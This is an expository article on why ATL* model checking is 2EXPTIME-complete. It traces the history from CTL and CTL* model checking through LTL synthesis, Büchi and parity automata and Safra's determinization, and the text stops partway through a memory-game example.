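# The 2EXPTIME complexity of ATL* model checking and what it means for verifying multi-agent systems

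## Background: agents, strategies, four logics and the meaning of 2EXPTIME

Alternating-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can guarantee over time, whatever the other agents do. The agents may be programs, robots, companies, or a controller and its environment. ATL* is the full version of the language. Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a finite model of a system satisfies a formula. For ATL*, this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. If the formula stays fixed and only the model grows, polynomial time is enough. In practice, a short requirement may be manageable on a large model, while a long one can be infeasible to check even on a tiny model.

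Temporal logic came into computer science in 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed using it to state requirements for systems that run indefinitely and keep reacting to their surroundings. The early logics treated such a system as closed, meaning that its current state alone settles what can happen next. A train approaching a crossing is an open system, because what happens to it also depends on the gate controller. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) ask whether an open system can make its choices so that a property holds whatever its environment chooses. Researchers had already met this question in program synthesis and control theory, but Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman gave it a notation of its own. They published a first version of their work in 1997.

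### Game structures and a two-process example

ATL and ATL* describe concurrent game structures, or game structures for short. A game structure has five parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set of propositions (basic facts such as "the gate is open"), with a label on each state listing the ones that are true there;
- for each agent in each state, a finite number of available moves, at least one;
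- a transition function, which assigns a next state to every state and every combination of moves.

At each step all agents choose a move at the same time, and the combination of moves determines exactly one next state. Repeating this forever produces a run, which is an infinite sequence of states. The usual measure of size is m, the number of transitions. Each state contributes the product of the numbers of moves available to the agents there, and m is the sum over all states. It can far exceed the number of states, since ten agents with two moves each produce 1,024 transitions out of a single state.

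A game structure with only one agent is a Kripke structure, the standard model of a closed system. Another special case is the turn-based structure, in which only one agent has a real choice in each state, as in chess.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the definition with two processes, a and b. Process a controls a variable x, which starts false. While x is false, a may keep it false or switch it to true. Once x is true, it stays true. Process b controls y under the same rule. The structure has four states.

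| State | x | y | Moves of a | Moves of b | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | false | false | keep, switch | keep, switch | q, qx, qy, qxy |
| qx | true | false | keep | keep, switch | qx, qxy |
| qy | false | true | keep, switch | keep | qy, qxy |
| qxy | true | true | keep | keep | qxy |

Counting move combinations gives 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 transitions.

In state q, b can make y true in one step by switching it, whatever a does. But b cannot make sure that x and y end up equal, because a may switch x if b keeps y false, and may keep x false if b switches y. Similarly, a cannot make sure that x and y end up different. So when one side cannot enforce a property, the other side may still be unable to prevent it. In turn-based structures, by contrast, whenever a coalition cannot enforce a condition, its opponents can enforce the opposite.

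A small change to the model alters the answer. Suppose b's second move means "switch y if a switches x in the same step, and otherwise leave y alone". With that move, b can guarantee that x and y are equal after one step. The modeler therefore has to decide which agents can react to which others within a single step, and a mistake changes the abilities a model checker reports.

### From LTL to ATL*

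All the logics in this family build on linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single run. It has two basic operators and two convenient abbreviations:

- Xp: p holds in the next state.
- p U r: r holds at some point, and p holds at every point before that.
- Fp: p holds now or at some later point ("eventually").
- Gp: p holds now and at every later point ("always").

"Every request eventually gets a grant" becomes G(req → F grant). Nesting the operators gives conditions on the long run. GF grant means that grants occur infinitely often, and FG ¬req means that from some point on there are no more requests. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so LTL cannot express that something is merely possible.

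CTL, or computation tree logic, fills that gap with two quantifiers over runs, A ("on every run from here") and E ("on some run from here"). Each quantifier comes with exactly one temporal operator. Alur and colleagues give an example from the Gigamax multiprocessor's cache-coherence protocol, the rules that keep the processors' copies of memory consistent. The protocol should never leave a processor permanently blocked from a memory cell. For a processor a, the CTL formula is AG(EF read ∧ EF write), which means that from every reachable state, there is some continuation in which processor a can read the cell and some continuation in which it can write to it.

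CTL* drops CTL's restriction to one temporal operator per path quantifier, so any LTL formula may follow A or E. For example, E(FG ¬req ∨ GF grant) means that on some run, either requests eventually stop or grants recur forever, and CTL has no equivalent formula.

ATL replaces the path quantifiers A and E with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is now a set of agents, called a coalition. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "coalition A has a strategy that guarantees". Like CTL, ATL allows one temporal operator per quantifier. The memory requirement becomes AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write). This is stronger than the CTL formula because it requires that a can reach its memory whatever the other processors do, whereas the CTL formula is true even if a can reach it only when all of them cooperate.

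The old quantifiers survive as extreme cases of the new one. "Some run" is ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩, because everybody together can steer the system along any run it has. "Every run" is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, with the empty coalition, because what nobody needs to act for must happen anyway. (The leading AG in the ATL formula above is shorthand for ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G.)

ATL* stands to ATL as CTL* stands to CTL. Its grammar has state formulas φ, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ, which are true or false on a run:

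φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | Xψ | ψ U ψ

The standard example, again from Alur and colleagues, is

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬req ∨ GF grant)

or "a can ensure that requests stop or grants recur for ever". It is a natural thing to want from a server: if requests keep coming, so do grants. Suppose the clients decide when to send requests, and a can issue a grant only in answer to one. Then a has a winning strategy, which is to grant every request. Yet a can guarantee neither half of the condition separately. The clients may go on asking for ever, which defeats the first half, or fall silent, which defeats the second. The strategy works only because the "or" sits inside the quantifier, where the clients' behaviour may decide which half comes true.

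Neither smaller logic can express this property. In models where a is the only agent, ATL has exactly the power of CTL, and the formula becomes the CTL* example given earlier, which CTL cannot express. For CTL*, suppose that requests never stop and a single agent decides at each step whether to issue a grant. The formula is true if that agent is a and false if it is another agent. The possible runs are the same in both cases, and the truth of a CTL* formula depends only on the runs, so every CTL* formula has the same truth value in both models.

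### Strategies and memory

A strategy for an agent is a function that takes the history so far, a finite sequence of states, and returns one of the moves open to the agent in the last state. Such strategies have perfect recall, since the choice may depend on the whole history. Once each member of a coalition A has picked a strategy, the outcome set contains every run from a state q that the other agents' behaviour could still produce. State q satisfies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ if the members of A have strategies for which every run in the outcome set satisfies ψ. This must hold whether the other agents are hostile, indifferent or broken.

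A simpler definition, called memoryless, would let the move depend on the current state alone. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, present the theorem that every ATL formula has the same truth value with memoryless strategies as with perfect recall. They prove that this is not true of ATL*, using a model with one agent and the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(Xp ∧ XX¬p), which holds if a can make p true after one step and false after two.

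The two-process structure shows the same effect with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(X¬x ∧ XXx), which requires a to leave x false for one step and make it true at the next. With perfect recall, a can do this by playing "keep" and then "switch", so the formula is true. A memoryless agent must always choose the same move in state q, and the formula is false. If that move is "switch", x becomes true too early. If it is "keep", then b may also keep, which returns the system to q, where a keeps again and x is still false after two steps.

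This is why perfect recall is the default for ATL*. A path formula can require events several steps apart to happen in a particular order, and the right move then depends on which of them have already happened. Ruling out memory would make some formulas false even though agents with memory could fulfil them. Perfect recall is also a realistic assumption. Alur and colleagues point out that whenever a winning strategy exists on a finite game structure, there is also one that needs only a finite amount of information about the past, so a finite controller can carry it out. Model checking is easier for memoryless agents, where it is PSPACE-complete, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends that bound to formulas that also constrain long-run average payoffs.

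The definition also assumes that every agent sees the whole state at every step. Model checking is often much harder when agents see only part of it.

### P, PSPACE, EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with n, the length of the input. For model checking the input consists of the model and the formula together. Four classes matter for the comparison of these logics:

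- P (also PTIME): problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
- PSPACE: problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
- EXPTIME: problems solvable in time 2^p(n), where p is some polynomial.
- 2EXPTIME: problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)), an exponential in the exponent.

Each class contains the ones before it. The step from single to double exponential growth is hard to picture without numbers.

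| n | n² | 2^n | 2^(2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

At a billion steps per second, a computation of 2^(2^n) steps takes about four seconds for n = 5 and about 580 years for n = 6.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. For PSPACE and larger classes, the translation must run in polynomial time. For P, the translation must be more restricted, because otherwise almost every problem in P would count as hard for P. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it. Completeness therefore gives both an upper bound, from an algorithm that solves the problem within the class's resource limit, and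 a lower bound that applies to all algorithms.

Jamroga and Penczek caution that a complexity classification refers only to the hardest instances and ignores constant factors, though they still consider it a good indication of how well a problem scales. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can have many easy inputs, and some ATL* tools depend on that.

The lower bound for 2EXPTIME-complete problems is unusually firm because it rests on a theorem. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem. In its modern form, the theorem is that for any reasonable time bound f(n), some problem can be solved in time proportional to f(n) · log f(n) but not in time of a lower order than f(n). To prove this, suppose that some program could decide much faster than f whether a given program accepts its own text within f steps. It could be used to build a second program that reads a program's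 text, finds out whether that program accepts its own text within f steps, and gives the opposite answer. When run on its own text, the second program would accept within f steps exactly if it did not, which is a contradiction.

The theorem, applied to f(n) = 2^(2^n), gives a problem in 2EXPTIME that is not in EXPTIME. Any problem in 2EXPTIME can be translated in polynomial time into a model and a formula whose combined length is at most polynomial in the length of the original input. If ATL* model checking had an algorithm with running time 2^p(n), where p is a polynomial, then the translation followed by that algorithm would solve every problem in 2EXPTIME in single-exponential time, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. This contradicts the theorem, so ATL* model checking has no single-exponential algorithm.

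The argument does not depend on whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. That question is still open, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, ranks it as the biggest open problem in all of mathematics. The argument does not carry over to CTL*, whose model-checking problem is PSPACE-complete. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems lack polynomial algorithms, although few researchers expect one to exist.

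### Joint complexity and structure complexity

A single complexity measure for model and formula together can mislead, because a model may have millions of states while an engineer's requirement often fits on one line. Alur and colleagues therefore use two measures. Joint complexity counts both model and formula as input. Structure complexity holds the formula fixed and measures how the required resources grow with the size of the model. They consider structure complexity of particular practical interest, since model size is the most common bottleneck.

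Model checking for ATL is PTIME-complete, whether complexity is measured in the structure and formula together or in the structure alone. For ATL*, it is 2EXPTIME-complete in the structure and formula together but PTIME-complete in the structure alone. The joint classifications have not changed since, and *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) lists the same ones for perfect-recall strategies.

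The favorable results for large models have a limitation, which Alur and colleagues note in a footnote. Both measures are based on the number of transitions in the game structure, but engineers seldom write a model out state by state. They describe it with variables and rules, and thirty true-or-false variables are enough for about a billion states. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can therefore still take time exponential in the length of the engineer's description.

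## Checking systems without opponents: CTL and CTL* (1981–1987)

The time needed to model-check ATL* grows much faster with the length of the formula than with the size of the model. This pattern first appeared in logics for closed systems, where nobody can interfere and only the set of possible runs matters. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson published a model-checking algorithm for CTL in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently built a checker for a weaker temporal logic around the same time. Before that, anyone who wanted certainty about a concurrent program had to write a proof by hand. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla argued in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986) that finite-state systems do not need such proofs, because a computer can search the graph of states instead.

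### Labelling states, shortest subformula first

The CTL algorithm labels each state with the subformulas that are true there. It starts with the shortest subformulas, so when it reaches a longer one, it has already labelled the states where each part is true. It can then handle "and" and "not" directly from those labels. For EXf, it adds the label EXf to every state that has a transition to a state labelled f.

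"Eventually" takes repeated backward steps. To find the states where EFf is true:

1. Start with the set of all states labelled f.
2. Add every state that has at least one transition into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

For AFf, "on every run, eventually f", step 2 changes to add a state only if all its transitions lead into the set. For E(f U g), the search starts from the states labelled g and adds only states labelled f. AGf, "on every run, always f", can be checked with the search for EF, since it means the same as ¬EF¬f.

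Take a server with four states:

| State | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle | none | idle, waiting |
| waiting | req | waiting, served, stuck |
| served | grant | idle |
| stuck | req | stuck |

The requirement AG(req → EF grant) means that whenever there is a request, a grant is still possible. Without the abbreviations, it is ¬EF(req ∧ ¬EF grant), which the algorithm evaluates from the inside out.

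- EF grant: the search starts with served, adds waiting in the first round and idle in the second, and then stops.
- req ∧ ¬EF grant: only stuck qualifies.
- EF(req ∧ ¬EF grant): the search starts with stuck and adds waiting, then idle, then served, so all four states get the label.
- The negation is therefore true nowhere, and the requirement fails.

The path idle, waiting, stuck shows how the requirement fails. If an engineer removes the transition from waiting to stuck, the last search finds only stuck, and the requirement is true in the other three states. The stronger requirement AG(req → AF grant) still fails after this repair. The search for AF grant starts with served and cannot add waiting, because waiting has a transition to itself and the server might stay there forever.

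Each state enters the set at most once, and the algorithm then examines only the transitions leading into that state. (For AF, it also keeps a count, for each state, of the transitions that do not yet lead into the set.) One search therefore examines each transition at most once. A formula of length l has at most l subformulas, so for a model with m transitions the total time is O(m·l), which is linear in the size of both the model and the formula.

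Clarke and colleagues had a working checker, EMC, from January 1982. It handled graphs of several hundred states in seconds, and they expected the method to be useful for up to a few thousand states. When a formula of the form AGf failed, EMC could print a path to a state where f was false, as in the server example. Clarke and Bud Mishra used EMC to find an error in a circuit from a well-known textbook on chip design, and then to verify a corrected version.

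### Fairness and the step to CTL*

One of EMC's test cases showed a limitation of CTL. In the alternating bit protocol, a sender repeats each message until an acknowledgment arrives, and a control bit lets the receiver recognise duplicates. Clarke and colleagues modelled it with 251 states and a channel that could lose or garble anything. They checked three formulas that together require messages to arrive correctly and in order. All three were false because the model contains runs on which the channel destroys every retransmission.

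Engineers usually want to exclude such runs and consider only fair ones, on which, for example, some messages get through. CTL cannot express this restriction, so Clarke and colleagues redefined the quantifiers A and E to range only over runs that visit certain sets of states infinitely often. All three formulas were then true, and the running time grew only by a factor equal to the number of fairness conditions.

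CTL* needs no such change of meaning, because the assumption fits into the formula. A(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ → F r) means that r eventually happens on every run where each of n processes keeps taking steps. The price is a harder model-checking problem, though nested quantifiers are not what makes it hard. Emerson and Lei (1985), in *Modalities for Model Checking*, showed how to strip them off one at a time:

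1. Find a subformula Eψ in which ψ contains no further quantifier, so that ψ is an ordinary LTL formula.
2. With a procedure for LTL, find the states from which some run satisfies ψ.
3. Label those states with a new proposition Q, and write Q in place of Eψ.
4. Repeat until no quantifier is left. Aψ is ¬E¬ψ, so it needs no separate treatment.

For E(FG E(GF grant)), the first pass marks with Q the states from which some run has infinitely many grants, and the second checks E(FG Q). The number of passes is at most the length of the formula, and the total complexity is of the same order as that of the LTL procedure. CTL* model checking therefore reduces to deciding whether some run from a given state satisfies an LTL formula ψ.

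### From a path formula to a Büchi automaton

The standard method converts ψ into a Büchi automaton, which has finitely many states, some of them accepting. The automaton reads an infinite run of the model one step at a time, taking as input the propositions true at each step. It may be nondeterministic, meaning that the same state and input can allow several next states, and choosing among them is called guessing. It accepts a run if some sequence of choices takes it through accepting states infinitely often.

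The formula F(req ∧ G¬grant) means that at some point there is a request and from then on there is never a grant. An automaton with two states can recognize it. In state 0, the automaton can read any step and stay there. If the step has a request and no grant, it may instead move to state 1. State 1 is accepting, and the automaton stays there as long as no grant appears. If one does, it has no next state. The move from 0 to 1 is a guess that no grant will come later, because the run so far can't settle this.

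Büchi automata cannot always avoid guessing. Vardi proves in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* that no deterministic Büchi automaton, one with a single next state for each state and input, accepts exactly the runs that satisfy FGp. If there were one, it would reach an accepting state after finitely many steps of a run where p is always true. If p then becomes false for one step and stays true afterwards, the new run also satisfies FGp. The automaton behaves the same way up to the change, so it must later reach an accepting state again. Making p false for one step after each such visit, without end, gives a run where p is false infinitely often. The automaton still visits accepting states infinitely often, so it wrongly accepts this run.

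The general construction works for every LTL formula. Wolper, in *Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas*, derives it from the idea of labelling each step of a run with subformulas of ψ that are true from there on. The sets of subformulas become the states of the automaton, and simple rules determine which set may follow which:

- A proposition or negated proposition in the current set must agree with what the automaton reads.
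- If f ∧ g is in the set, both parts are too. If f ∨ g is in the set, at least one part is.
- If Xf is in the current set, f is in the next one.
- If f U g is in the current set, then either g is in it too, or f is in it and f U g is in the next set.
- If Gf is in the current set, f is in it too and Gf is in the next set.

The automaton starts in any set that contains ψ. These rules alone would let a run keep f U g in its sets forever without g ever becoming true. The acceptance condition excludes such runs by requiring, for every subformula f U g (with Ff treated as "true U f"), that the automaton is infinitely often in a set that contains g or does not contain f U g. A counter that goes through these requirements in turn combines them into one, but it multiplies the number of states by the number of "until" subformulas.

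A formula of length |ψ| has at most about |ψ| subformulas, and so at most about 2^|ψ| sets of subformulas. The automaton therefore has 2^O(|ψ|) states, where the O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Büchi's work of 1962 already implied that such automata exist, but constructing them through his logic can produce a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, based model checking directly on the single-exponential translation.

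### Looking for one run

To check Eψ, the algorithm searches a graph whose nodes are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. One pair leads to another if the model has the transition and the automaton can make its move while reading the propositions of the current model state. Some run satisfies ψ exactly if a starting pair can reach a cycle containing a pair whose automaton state is accepting. An accepted run visits such pairs infinitely often, and because there are finitely many, it must visit one of them twice, which gives a cycle. Conversely, following a path to such a cycle and repeating the cycle forever gives an accepted run.

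The server example has four model states and two automaton states, so there are eight pairs. The search goes from (idle, 0) to (waiting, 0) and then to (waiting, 1), whose transition to itself is an accepting cycle. This cycle corresponds to the run on which the server enters waiting and never leaves, so F(req ∧ G¬grant) is true on some run and A(G(req → F grant)) is false at idle.

The combined graph has at most m·2^O(|ψ|) transitions, and a depth-first search can find an accepting cycle in time linear in its size, so the running time is m·2^O(|ψ|).

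Only one exponential appears because the checker searches for a single run. It picks the model's next state and the automaton's next state together, so it can always choose a continuation that fits the automaton's guess. If an opponent picked some of the model's moves after the automaton had guessed, those moves could make the guess wrong. Without an opponent, the guess doesn't have to be right for every possible future, so the checker can use the nondeterministic automaton without first making it deterministic.

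The same problem needs much less memory than time. Storing one pair takes only about log m + O(|ψ|) bits, and two sets can be tested against the rules for sets of subformulas without building the rest of the automaton. A nondeterministic procedure can therefore follow a path through the combined graph while storing only the current pair, the next pair and one accepting pair to which it must return. By Walter Savitch's 1970 theorem, a deterministic algorithm can do the same search with at most the square of that memory, up to a constant factor. To decide whether one pair can reach another within 2^k steps, it tries every possible midpoint and tests each half separately, reusing the same memory. The recursion depth is at most logarithmic in the number of pairs, and each level stores a few pairs, so the total is O((|ψ| + log m)²) bits. This algorithm repeats much of its work and can run much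 longer than the depth-first search, so the bounds on time and memory come from two different procedures.

This puts the problem in PSPACE. Prasad Sistla and Clarke showed in 1982 that it is also PSPACE-hard, because a formula can describe any computation by a machine that uses a polynomial amount of memory. A run of a simple model lists the machine's successive memory contents, cell by cell. The formula requires each cell to agree with the neighbouring cells in the previous copy, which are only polynomially many steps earlier and so can be reached with X operators. Some run satisfies the formula exactly when the machine accepts. Clarke and colleagues combined this result with a method that replaces inner quantifiers with new propositions, and concluded that CTL* model checking is PSPACE-complete.

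A small change to the path formula can make model checking much harder. Emerson and Lei compare two similar conjunctions. Model checking is NP-hard for E(Fp₁ ∧ … ∧ Fpₙ) but takes linear time for E(GFp₁ ∧ … ∧ GFpₙ). In the first case, a run may have to visit n different states in a graph where some steps are irreversible, and there can be exponentially many routes to consider. In the second, the run must keep returning to states that satisfy each pᵢ, so it is enough to find a reachable part of the graph that contains a state satisfying each pᵢ and in which every state can reach every other.

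### The argument for accepting the exponential

Clarke and colleagues took the PSPACE result as a reason to stay with CTL, whose algorithm is linear in both the model and the formula. Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli disagreed in 1985. Their LTL algorithm combined the model with a table of all the ways to satisfy the formula, and it ran in time exponential in the formula but only polynomial in the model. They argued that this is good enough in practice because formulas are short and models are large, so the growth in the model is what matters. They thought LTL at least as good a choice as CTL for model checking because it can express kinds of fairness that CTL cannot.

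Suppose a model has m = 1,000,000 transitions and checking it takes exactly m·2^|ψ| steps, at a billion steps per second. A formula of length 10 then takes about one second, and a formula of length 30 takes about twelve days. Doubling the number of transitions only doubles these times.

Emerson and Lei accepted the reasoning but used it to argue against the conclusion. If an exponential dependence on formula length is tolerable for LTL, then all of CTL* can be checked with the same order of complexity, and they saw no reason to give up its explicit path quantifiers.

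Whether formulas stay short depends on the system. The fairness formula A(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ → F r) gets longer with each added process, so the worst-case bound grows exponentially with the number of processes, although the automaton itself need not. To find a run that violates the formula, the automaton only has to wait for p₁, then p₂, and so on in rotation while r stays false, which takes about n states. Wolper also reports that, in experiments, the automata for the formulas most often used in verification can be kept quite small. The first published construction, however, produced an exponentially large automaton for every formula. Usable versions that build only the states they need came in the 1990s, about a decade after Lichtenstein and Pnueli made their argument.

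Later researchers often repeated this argument. Citing Lichtenstein and Pnueli, Vardi calls it reasonable for a time bound to be polynomial in the program and exponential in the specification, because specifications are usually short. For the same reason, Alur and colleagues report the structure complexity of ATL* separately. In *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), Mogavero, Murano and colleagues apply the argument to Strategy Logic, a more expressive relative of ATL* in which formulas can refer to individual strategies. Model-checking time for Strategy Logic grows faster in the size of the formula than any fixed tower of exponentials, but they argue that practical applications are possible because it is polynomial in the size of the model.

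The argument that formulas are short gets weaker the faster running time grows with formula length, because formulas must be shorter for checking to stay feasible. With doubly exponential growth, the worst case is already infeasible at length 6.

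## Synthesis against an environment: the first doubly exponential bound (1989–1992)

The CTL* algorithm takes exponential time in the length of the formula, and a second exponential appears when an opponent picks some of the steps of the run. Researchers found this about eight years before the first paper on ATL*, while working on program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification.

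### From Church's problem to LTL

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that takes a logical specification of a circuit's inputs and outputs and either builds a circuit that meets it or reports that none exists. The inputs arrive one step at a time without end, and the circuit has to produce each output before it sees the later inputs. Julius Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game in which one player chooses the inputs, the other chooses the outputs, and the specification determines who wins. They proved that an algorithm can determine which player has a winning strategy, and that if the output player can win, it can do so with finite memory, so a finite circuit is enough. Michael Rabin found another solution, using automata that read infinite trees.

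These algorithms took specifications in monadic second-order logic, which can express more than LTL, and their running time grew faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. After 1977, LTL offered a simpler specification language. But the first attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic, by Wolper and by Clarke and Emerson in the early 1980s, built some model satisfying the formula and extracted a program from it, without treating synthesis as a game against the environment.

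Vardi's *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* uses a printer to show what goes wrong. The specification requires that two jobs never print at the same time and that every submitted job eventually prints. A single-state model in which nobody submits a job and nothing prints satisfies it. That model cannot serve as a printer controller, because users decide whether to submit jobs and the model covers only the case in which they never do.

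In 1989 Martín Abadi, Leslie Lamport and Pierre Wolper, and independently Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner, reintroduced the environment as the system's opponent. They divided the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. A strategy for the system is a function that takes the sequence of inputs so far and returns the next outputs. An LTL formula ψ is realizable if some strategy makes ψ true for every infinite sequence of inputs. The realizability problem is to decide whether such a strategy exists, and the synthesis problem is to produce one.

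A formula can be satisfiable without being realizable. *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, by Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, gives the example G(q ↔ Xp), where p is an input and q an output. Many runs satisfy it, but the system would have to know at each step what the environment will do at the next one. The formula p U q, with q as the input, is also unrealizable because the environment may never make q true. *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, by Filiot, Jin and Raskin, adds the assumption that q eventually becomes true. The resulting formula, Fq → (p U q), is realizable because the system can keep p true all the time.

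Assumptions of this kind are easy to overlook. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, describes an arbiter that lends one resource to two clients. A client raises a request, gets a grant and later lowers the request, and the arbiter may withdraw the grant only after that. The specification forbids two grants at once and requires the arbiter to keep answering both clients. The algorithm finds it unrealizable, because one client may never return the resource, and the arbiter then can't serve the other. The designer has to add the assumption that clients return the resource. This assumption goes inside the path formula as the condition of an implication, which is one reason synthesis needs full LTL conditions and not only single temporal operators.

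In ATL* terms, ψ is realizable exactly when ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ is true in a model where the system's moves set the outputs and the environment's moves set the inputs. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman later used this correspondence to transfer the lower bound for synthesis to ATL*. The two sides take turns within each step, so, as in any turn-based structure, either the system can enforce ψ or the environment can enforce ¬ψ.

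### Why an automaton that guesses loses a winning game

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, gave an algorithm for LTL synthesis whose running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Like the CTL* check, it begins with a Büchi automaton for ψ that has 2^O(|ψ|) states. A coalition that can win the original game may still lose a combined game played on pairs of a model state and an automaton state, in which it makes the automaton's guesses along with its own moves. Winning the combined game does imply winning the original, because every run the coalition then allows satisfies ψ.

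Suppose the opponent decides at each step, for ever, whether p is true, and the coalition has no influence at all. Let ψ be FGp ∨ GF¬p. Every run satisfies it, because p is either false infinitely often or false only finitely often. The coalition therefore wins without doing anything. Under the rules that turn a formula into an automaton, however, the automaton starts in a set of subformulas that contains at least one half of the "or", and the opponent can respond to either choice:

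- If the set contains GF¬p, the opponent keeps p true for ever. The automaton waits for a ¬p that never comes, and the run is not accepting.
- If the set contains FGp, the automaton must at some step guess that p will stay true from then on. The opponent keeps p true until that step and then makes it false, and the automaton has no next state. If the automaton never makes the guess, FGp stays unfulfilled and the run is not accepting either.

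A one-state automaton that accepts everything would work for this formula, but the general translation works through the formula's parts and does not find it. The problem also affects formulas that are not true on every run. In the server example from ATL*, agent a can guarantee FG¬req ∨ GF grant but neither half alone, so an automaton that commits to either half fails against some behaviour of the clients. Vardi describes the mismatch in terms of foresight, which nondeterministic automata have and strategies lack.

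The solution is to use a deterministic automaton, whose state depends only on what has happened so far. It follows the game without adding choices, so each run of the game corresponds to exactly one run of the combined game, and the coalition wins the original game exactly if it wins the combined one. Deterministic parity automata are strong enough for this, but deterministic Büchi automata are not, as the example of FGp showed. Each state of a parity automaton has a number, called its priority, and the automaton accepts a run if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

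For FG¬req ∨ GF grant, three states suffice. The automaton moves to a state according to what it has just read:

| What the automaton reads | Priority of the next state |
|---|---|
| a grant | 0 |
| a request and no grant | 1 |
| neither | 2 |

If grants recur forever, the lowest recurring priority is 0, and the run is accepting. If grants stop while requests continue, it is 1, and the run is rejecting. If both stop, it is 2, and the run is accepting. The automaton never has to predict which half of the condition will hold.

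Pnueli and Rosner worked with Rabin's tree automata and an older acceptance condition, but determinism matters there for the same reason. A strategy is an infinite tree that branches on every possible input, and the automaton has to accept every branch. Two branches are identical until their inputs differ, so a guess made on the shared part would have to be right for both.

### Counting the exponentials

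We can remove guesses from an automaton that reads finite words by tracking the set of all states it could currently be in. For infinite runs, this set carries too little information. For example, the two-state automaton for FGp waits in state 0 and, on reading p, may move to the accepting state 1, where it stays only as long as p remains true. On a run where p is alternately true and false, the sets alternate between {0, 1} and {0}. State 1 appears infinitely often, but each time it comes from a new guess that fails one step later.

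Robert McNaughton nevertheless showed in 1966 how to determinize Büchi automata, with a doubly exponential increase in size. Applied to an automaton that is already exponentially large, his method would give a triple exponential. In 1988 Shmuel Safra found a construction that removes one exponential. Each state of the new automaton is a tree whose nodes contain sets of old states. The root contains all the states the old automaton could be in. Children split off to hold the states reached by guesses that have recently visited an accepting state. When a node's children together contain all its states, all its surviving guesses have made such a visit, so the construction marks the node and deletes the children. The run satisfies the formula if some node stays in the tree from some point on and is marked infinitely often. In the alternating example, the nodes that record visits to state 1 keep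 disappearing, so the construction correctly rejects the run.

An automaton with N states has N^O(N) trees of this kind. Here N is already 2^O(|ψ|), and the costs add up as follows.

| Step | Result | Size or time |
|---|---|---|
| formula to Büchi automaton | N states | N = 2^O(\|ψ\|) |
| Büchi automaton to deterministic parity automaton | N^O(N) states, O(N) priorities | 2^(2^O(\|ψ\|)) |
| solving the parity game | winner and strategy | 2^(2^O(\|ψ\|)) |

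The algorithm solves the game by working backwards, much like the search for AF. If the coalition only has to reach a target, it starts with the target and repeatedly adds every state where the coalition has a move that leads into the set whatever the opponent replies. A parity condition requires nested searches, about one level for each priority, and the classical methods take time (number of states)^O(number of priorities). This does not add a third exponential, because raising 2^(2^O(|ψ|)) to the power 2^O(|ψ|) only multiplies the exponent 2^O(|ψ|) by another 2^O(|ψ|), and the product is still 2^O(|ψ|).

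Determinization was the hardest step to implement. Vardi cites a 2005 experiment by Althoff, Thomas and Wallmeier in which a Büchi automaton with nine states became a deterministic one with 1,059,057 states. Later constructions produce smaller automata, but the worst-case blowup remains.

The algorithm also limits how large a winning strategy needs to be. As Kupferman and colleagues note, every realizable formula can be realized by a finite-state system with at most doubly exponentially many states. If the formula is unrealizable, an environment of at most that size can defeat every system.

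### A game that needs 2^(2^n) memory states

This analysis applies to only one algorithm, and another might find the strategy without Safra's trees. But a simple memory game shows that the strategy itself can be unavoidably large, whatever algorithm is used.

For a fixed number n, the opponent plays one of the symbols 0, 1, # and $ at each step. Whenever it plays # followed by n bits, it adds that n-bit word to a list. At some point it plays $ followed by another n-bit word. At the next step, the coalition must make a proposition "yes" true exactly if that word was on the list. The coalition wins automatically if the opponent never plays $, plays it more than once, or does not follow it with n bits.

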